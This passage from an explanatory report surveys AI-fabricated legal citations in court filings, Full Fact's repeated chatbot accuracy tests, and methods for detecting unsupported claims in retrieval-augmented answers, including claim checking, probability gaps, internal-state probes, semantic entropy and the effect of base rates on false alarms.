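| Fourth quarter, to late November | 117 |

Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. This fits *HALLUHARD*, where search removed most of the failed references. Use of AI has also grown, so the rate per AI-assisted filing may have fallen faster than the count. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law students working at firms over the summer had used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

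Other explanations are possible. Lawyers may have become more careful after three years of publicity, and judges may no longer write about every false citation. The latest quarters may also be incomplete, because it takes time for a court to rule on a filing and for Charlotin to find the ruling. The database lists the AI tool where it is known, but it has no column for whether the tool had searched the web, so it can't be used to isolate the effect of search.

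The count is also a poor measure of how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". When the database held 719 cases, Social Science Space called them a tiny share of American litigation, but added that courts may miss some. Charlotin finds American cases more easily because court information is more accessible there, so coverage is uneven. Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, as Hicks notes, so the total doesn't show how often lawyers make this mistake.

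Totals also depend on what each tracker counts. A separate tracker, Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 cases in October 2026, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

#### Misreported cases

The database distinguishes fabricated authorities from misrepresented ones, and a single filing can contain both. For a British immigration case from November 2025, Charlotin lists one fabricated authority and four misrepresented. The tribunal's decision led to the lawyer being referred to their professional regulator.

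A court or an opponent can detect a fabricated case by searching for it and not finding it. Detecting a misrepresented case requires reading the judgment and comparing it with the brief, so courts probably miss more misrepresented cases than fabricated ones. If AI tools now fabricate fewer cases but misrepresent about as many, the number of recorded errors could fall faster than the actual number.

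A Delaware case shows how the second error can remain after a correction. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, the defendants told the court in January 2026 that the plaintiffs' brief contained made-up quotations and legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day to revising the brief with an AI tool without verifying the citations, and filed a new version. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the new version dropped the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. Checking only that the cited cases exist would not catch such misstatements of the law.

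Some court rules now address both invented sources and inaccurate citations. According to UNC Law Library, one American state changed its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities in their filings "exist and are accurately cited".

### Chatbots and public information

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested the answers that the general public might get from chatbots. It asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff compared the answers with the charity's own reference answers and scored them for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency includes whether a chatbot cites good sources and admits uncertainty.

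The results in Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* are mixed. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. The main faults were of other kinds:

- Some chatbots presented outdated information as current, or missed a change in a policy or figure.
- Several gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations.
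- They were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources.
- In a handful of cases, a chatbot's answers to the same question did not stay consistent, and one chatbot abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

All of these faults can occur even when the cited source is real. A chatbot might cite a genuine page about the rules in England for a claim about the whole United Kingdom. The link will work and the page may even be up to date, but it does not support the claim. An old page can also support every word of an answer that is no longer true.

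The most useful feature of Full Fact's design is that it asks the same questions every day. A benchmark that asks each question once can't show whether a user would have received a different answer the next day. However, Full Fact uses only twenty-two questions, chosen for their public importance. They can reveal types of error, but they can't provide an error rate for chatbots in general, and repeating them for ten weeks doesn't make them more representative. Full Fact also collects individual mistakes, such as the chatbot Grok's identification of a video of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv. These examples show that an error can happen, but they can't provide an error rate because nobody counts the correct answers.

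In a larger test from 2025, journalists from 22 public service media organizations in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news and assessed more than 3,000 responses. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that 45% of the responses had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31% of responses, followed by factual inaccuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. The sourcing figure covers many problems besides invented sources, so it doesn't measure how often chatbots invent them. The chatbots tested are also now more than a year old, and the questions were about recent events, where sources change quickly and a model's training is least likely to help.

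## How can an unsupported answer be detected?

Few readers open every source behind an answer, so developers write programs to look for statements that the supplied text does not support. The most direct method compares each claim in the answer with the text. Methods that need less computation use indirect signs, such as an answer that changes each time the model generates it.

### Checking one claim at a time

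Suppose a model has the passage about the invented Orvale Harbour Museum and answers, "The Orvale Harbour Museum opened in 1987, and the architect Henrik Vaal designed its building." A checker works as follows:

1. Split the answer into claims that make sense on their own. The second half needs the museum's name in place of "its".
2. Find the part of the context that bears on each claim.
3. Decide whether that part supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it out.
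4. Combine the verdicts.

| Claim | Relevant text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Orvale Harbour Museum opened in 1987. | "opened in 1987" | Supported |
| Henrik Vaal designed the Orvale Harbour Museum's building. | "a former customs house", with no designer | Left out |

A strict checker flags the whole answer because of the second claim, while a checker that reports the share of supported claims gives it 50%. If the answer had given the year as 1992, the first claim would contradict the passage. Splitting an answer into claims can also introduce errors. If the answer said that Vaal "may have" designed the building and the splitter dropped "may have", the checker would judge whether Vaal designed it, which the model never claimed.

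### RT4CHART

RT4CHART, which Yu and colleagues released in March 2026, follows these steps but checks every claim twice. A language model first splits the answer into claims without seeing the context, so that the context can't influence their wording.

The local check divides the context into overlapping windows of 25 sentences, and a judge model compares each claim with each window. If any window contradicts the claim, the claim counts as contradicted. Otherwise, it counts as supported if at least one window supports it. If no window does either, the claim is provisionally labeled baseless.

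The global check then gives the judge the full context, and the judge's verdict at this stage is final. If the local check found a window that supports or contradicts the claim, the judge also gets that window as a hint. The answer fails if any claim is judged contradicted or baseless.

The global check handles claims whose evidence is scattered across the context. In one example, an answer says that verified new users can extend a free trial once, by seven days. One sentence of the context links the extension to the free trial, another restricts it to new users who have verified their identity, and a third gives its length. When the windows are very short, none contains all three sentences, so only the global check finds the support.

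Yu and colleagues tested the method on two relabelled versions of RAGTruth, a collection of annotated answers. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are unsupported, recall is the share of unsupported answers that the method flags, and F1 combines the two.

| Test set | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth++ (408 answers) | RT4CHART | 84.5% | 71.8% | 77.6% |
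| | One prompt to the same judge | 86.1% | 63.0% | 72.7% |
| | Vectara's commercial detector | 100% | 26.9% | 42.4% |
| RAGTruth-Enhance (2,675 answers) | RT4CHART | 78.1% | 92.0% | 84.5% |
| | Vectara's commercial detector | 89.4% | 60.8% | 72.4% |

Yu and colleagues stress RT4CHART's gain over the best existing detector, Vectara's. But on RAGTruth++, a single prompt to the same judge, GPT-4o mini, achieved most of that gain without any claims or windows. Splitting the answer helped far more with finding the faulty words, where RT4CHART's F1 was 40.4%, compared with 8.1% for the single prompt. The global check raised recall on RAGTruth++ from 65.5% to 71.8% but left F1 on the larger set unchanged. A full check costs about one cent per answer.

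The relabelling also showed that human annotators miss many errors. A second round of annotation on the 408 answers raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. In one answer, a model had turned "100 people", 95 passengers and 5 crew, into "100 passengers and 5 crew". The labels of the larger set may favour RT4CHART somewhat, because a language model chose which answers the annotators re-examined. Errors that language models tend to overlook could have stayed unmarked, although a check of 70 of the other answers found over 98% of the labels correct.

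### Comparing probabilities with and without the context

Context-aware decoding compares a token's probability with and without the passage in order to change the answer. The same comparison can test an answer that already exists. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, scores each sentence by its average gap:

> gap = average over the sentence's tokens of (log probability with the context − log probability without it)

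In the earlier museum example, the passage raised the probability of "1987" from 12% to 62%, which adds about 1.6 to its log probability. If "Vaal" has a probability of 2% both with and without the passage, the passage adds nothing. A sentence is suspicious if the passage adds little, on average, to the log probability of its words. A different model from the one that wrote the answer can compute the probabilities, so the method also works on answers from closed commercial models.

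Bouke tested the gap on answers from RAGTruth, meeting summaries from TofuEval, and short answers to mostly biomedical questions from RAGBench. The table gives the AUROC for separating unsupported sentences from supported ones. MiniCheck is a model trained for fact-checking.

| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability gap, 14-billion-parameter model | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
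| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Judge model, 14 billion parameters | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The gap is less accurate than either alternative, but with a 1.5-billion-parameter model it still reached 0.717 on RAGTruth, using about one forty-seventh of the judge's computation.

Bouke attributes the weak result on RAGBench partly to parametric knowledge. If a model already gives "Paris" a probability of 99% as the capital of France, a passage stating this can hardly raise that probability, so a supported sentence looks unsupported. A passage about a harbour museum may also make an invented detail about harbours more probable, so that the detail looks supported.

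### Reading internal states

The Commit-Abstain study used a model's internal signals to predict whether a question was answerable. Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, use such signals to compare a finished answer with its evidence:

1. Average the model's internal states over the eight most informative answer tokens at a middle layer. The result is a list of numbers, *a*.
2. Convert the retrieved text into another list, *d*, with a separate small model and a simple linear mapping.
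3. Compute the distance *D* between the two lists.
4. Flag the answer if *D* is above a threshold.

The distance is:

> *D* = √((*a* − *d*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*a* − *d*))

Σ records how much each number normally varies and how the numbers vary together, so a difference in an unusual direction counts for more. The mapping, Σ and the threshold all come from 200 calibration examples.

On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, LatentAudit had an AUROC of 0.942 with Llama-3-8B. GPT-4o, used as a judge, reached 0.948 but took about 5.3 seconds per answer, while LatentAudit took less than a millisecond.

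These figures probably overstate how well the detector would catch ordinary made-up details. The researchers created the unsupported cases by replacing the retrieved text with text that contradicted the answer, so the detector mostly had to notice a mismatched document. A made-up architect in an otherwise accurate answer is a subtler fault. The researchers also tested incomplete evidence, which is closer to that case. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, the AUROC was about 0.99 for contradictions but 0.82 to 0.86 for incomplete evidence. They tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

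LatentAudit needs access to the internal states of the model that wrote the answer. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) removes this requirement by running the context, question and answer through a second, open model and training a probe on that model's internal states. A single probe worked for answers from six different models. When one model's answers were left out of the training data, the probe's AUROC on those answers fell by only about 0.02.

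### Measuring disagreement between answers

A model that is guessing may guess differently each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used this to detect false closed-book answers, which they checked against the world's record. Their method samples ten answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. In its simplest form, semantic entropy is then:

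> semantic entropy = −Σ *p*(*C*) log *p*(*C*)

Here *p*(*C*) is the share of answers in group *C*. If a model names Henrik Vaal as the architect in four of ten answers and two other people in three answers each, the entropy is about 1.09. The entropy is zero if all ten answers agree.

Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of question set and model, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from the exact wording. It can detect arbitrary errors, which Farquhar and colleagues call "confabulations", but not errors that the model repeats every time. But Kim and colleagues use "confabulations" for errors that persist however one phrases the question, and found these much harder to detect from a model's uncertainty.

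Repeated errors are a serious problem for semantic entropy in more recent tests. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested the method with GPT-5.4 on seven question sets, and its AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.62, close to chance. For between 39% and 99% of the questions with hallucinated answers, depending on the set, the sampled answers were all grouped as having the same meaning, so the entropy was zero.

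Some of this may be due to how Pawar and colleagues grouped answers. They used the similarity of the answers' numerical representations instead of whether the answers imply each other, which could merge two answers that differ only in a date. Their other methods add the probabilities of individual tokens, which can reveal uncertainty about a single digit. The best method for each set scored between 0.67 and 0.81, but no method was best on every set.

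Sampling ten answers also takes a lot of computation. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a successor by Kossen and colleagues that uses probes to get a similar uncertainty signal with less computation.

### When a faithfulness score rewards having no evidence

*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, May 2026) shows how a score can be wrong. Bal and Puhan asked GPT-4o-mini 250 questions, using five ways of retrieving text and once with no text. GPT-4o-mini also graded the answers.

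| Condition | Faithfulness | Relevance of the answer to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Five retrieval methods | 0.893–0.902 | 0.658–0.701 |
| No retrieved text | 0.978 | 0.287 |

The answers generated without evidence had the highest faithfulness score. Bal and Puhan explain that the software they used checks for claims that contradict the context, and no claim can contradict an empty context. The study's prompt also told the model to say when its sources were insufficient, so some of the answers may have been abstentions, which would contain few claims to check.

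Even with a context, a score that counts only contradictions would treat "Henrik Vaal designed the building" as faithful, because the museum passage does not contradict it. The scores of about 0.9 for the retrieval methods may therefore also be too high. A score that requires support for every claim would mark this invented claim as unfaithful, with or without a passage.

### Why most alarms can be false

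Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 50 of which are unsupported, and a detector is right 90% of the time on both kinds. It flags 45 of the unsupported answers and 95 of the 950 sound ones. Only 45 of its 140 flags, or about a third, are correct. The proportion depends heavily on how common unsupported answers are:

| Unsupported answers per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
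|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

Both ends of this range occur in practice. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) reports that annotators marked unsupported material in 51.2% of Llama-2-7B's answers in RAGTruth's question-answering data, but only 4.4% of GPT-4's. As models improve, a larger share of the same detector's flags are false alarms. AUROC does not reveal this, because it does not depend on how common the errors are.

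The claim checker in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) had a good AUROC of 0.881, but of the 2,584 claims it flagged, annotators had marked only 1,035 as unsupported. The true share of unsupported claims is probably higher, because the study used RAGTruth's original labels, which miss many errors. When the system deleted, replaced or rewrote the flagged claims, it changed 83.5% of the answers in which annotators had found no unsupported claims.

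RT4CHART would have the same problem. Roughly 59% of the answers in its larger test set are unsupported, judging by RAGTruth's original labels and the increase Yu and colleagues found. Its precision of 78.1% implies that it flagged more than a third of the sound answers. If only 5% of answers were unsupported and its error rates stayed the same, about one in nine of its flags would be correct.

A detector can still be useful when few answers are unsupported. In the example with 50 unsupported answers, only five are among the 860 that pass, so the error rate falls from 5% for all answers to 0.6% for those that pass. A second check of the 140 flagged answers, equally accurate and with independent errors, would leave about 41 correct flags and 10 false ones, but would miss another four or five unsupported answers. Two language models are unlikely to make fully independent errors, so the real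 gain would be smaller.

### How far do judge models agree with people?

Judge models often agree with people about as much as people agree with each other. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), judges matched one annotator on 80.4% to 90.2% of claims, while two annotators matched each other on 87.8% of a smaller sample. GPT-5.2 was stricter than the annotator and flagged 12 claims that the annotator accepted. Agreement also depends on the judge. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), Qwen3-32B disagreed with a person on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the test set, and Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 28.6%.

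A language model can give nearly the same average score as human raters and still disagree with them about individual answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a chatbot for university policies, the average groundedness score was 1.67 out of 2 from GPT-5.4 and 1.63 from human raters. But their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect, was only 0.40. GPT-5.4 could therefore estimate the chatbot's average groundedness much better than it could identify the poorly grounded answers.

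A judge model can look better than it is if developers adjust its prompt on the same examples they use to test it. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tuned a prompt using DeepSeek as the judge. DeepSeek's agreement with human labels, measured by kappa, dropped from 0.56 on the tuning examples to 0.35 on new ones, while another model, Kimi, stayed at 0.71.

Mulakkayala and colleagues had three judges grade 916 answers after rewriting the flagged claims. Qwen found unsupported content in 65.2% of the answers and Gemma in 97.7%, yet all three judges ranked the repair methods in the same order. Judges seem more reliable for comparing systems than for measuring how often one system produces unsupported content.

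### Errors that a detector was not built for

A signal that detects unsupported answers from one model can fail on another's. Shen tested a detector that assumes invented sentences are less similar to the retrieved text than supported ones. This held weakly for three Llama-2 models, but for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, hallucinated answers were on average more similar to the text than supported ones. When asked how to clean under a laptop's keys, GPT-4 added an unsupported step in wording so close to the passages that the answer got the highest possible score. The size of the reversal is uncertain because the test set contained only about six hallucinated answers from GPT-4 and eleven from GPT-3.5. Still, any similarity measure is likely to miss fluent inventions that borrow the source's wording.

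*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) argues that hallucinations arise from different failures, and that each family of detectors detects only some of these failures. RT4CHART, for example, can miss a change in certainty, such as when a source says something might be true and the answer states it as fact.

Unsupported answers based on decoys are especially hard to detect. Suppose a model answers that the Orvale museum's Lisbon branch opened in 1987, but the passage never mentions a Lisbon branch. The passage makes "1987" more probable, so the probability gap may suggest that the answer is supported. If the model gives the same year every time, semantic entropy is zero. Claim-by-claim checking is most likely to catch the error, provided that the splitter keeps the words "Lisbon branch" and the judge detects that the branch is missing from the passage.
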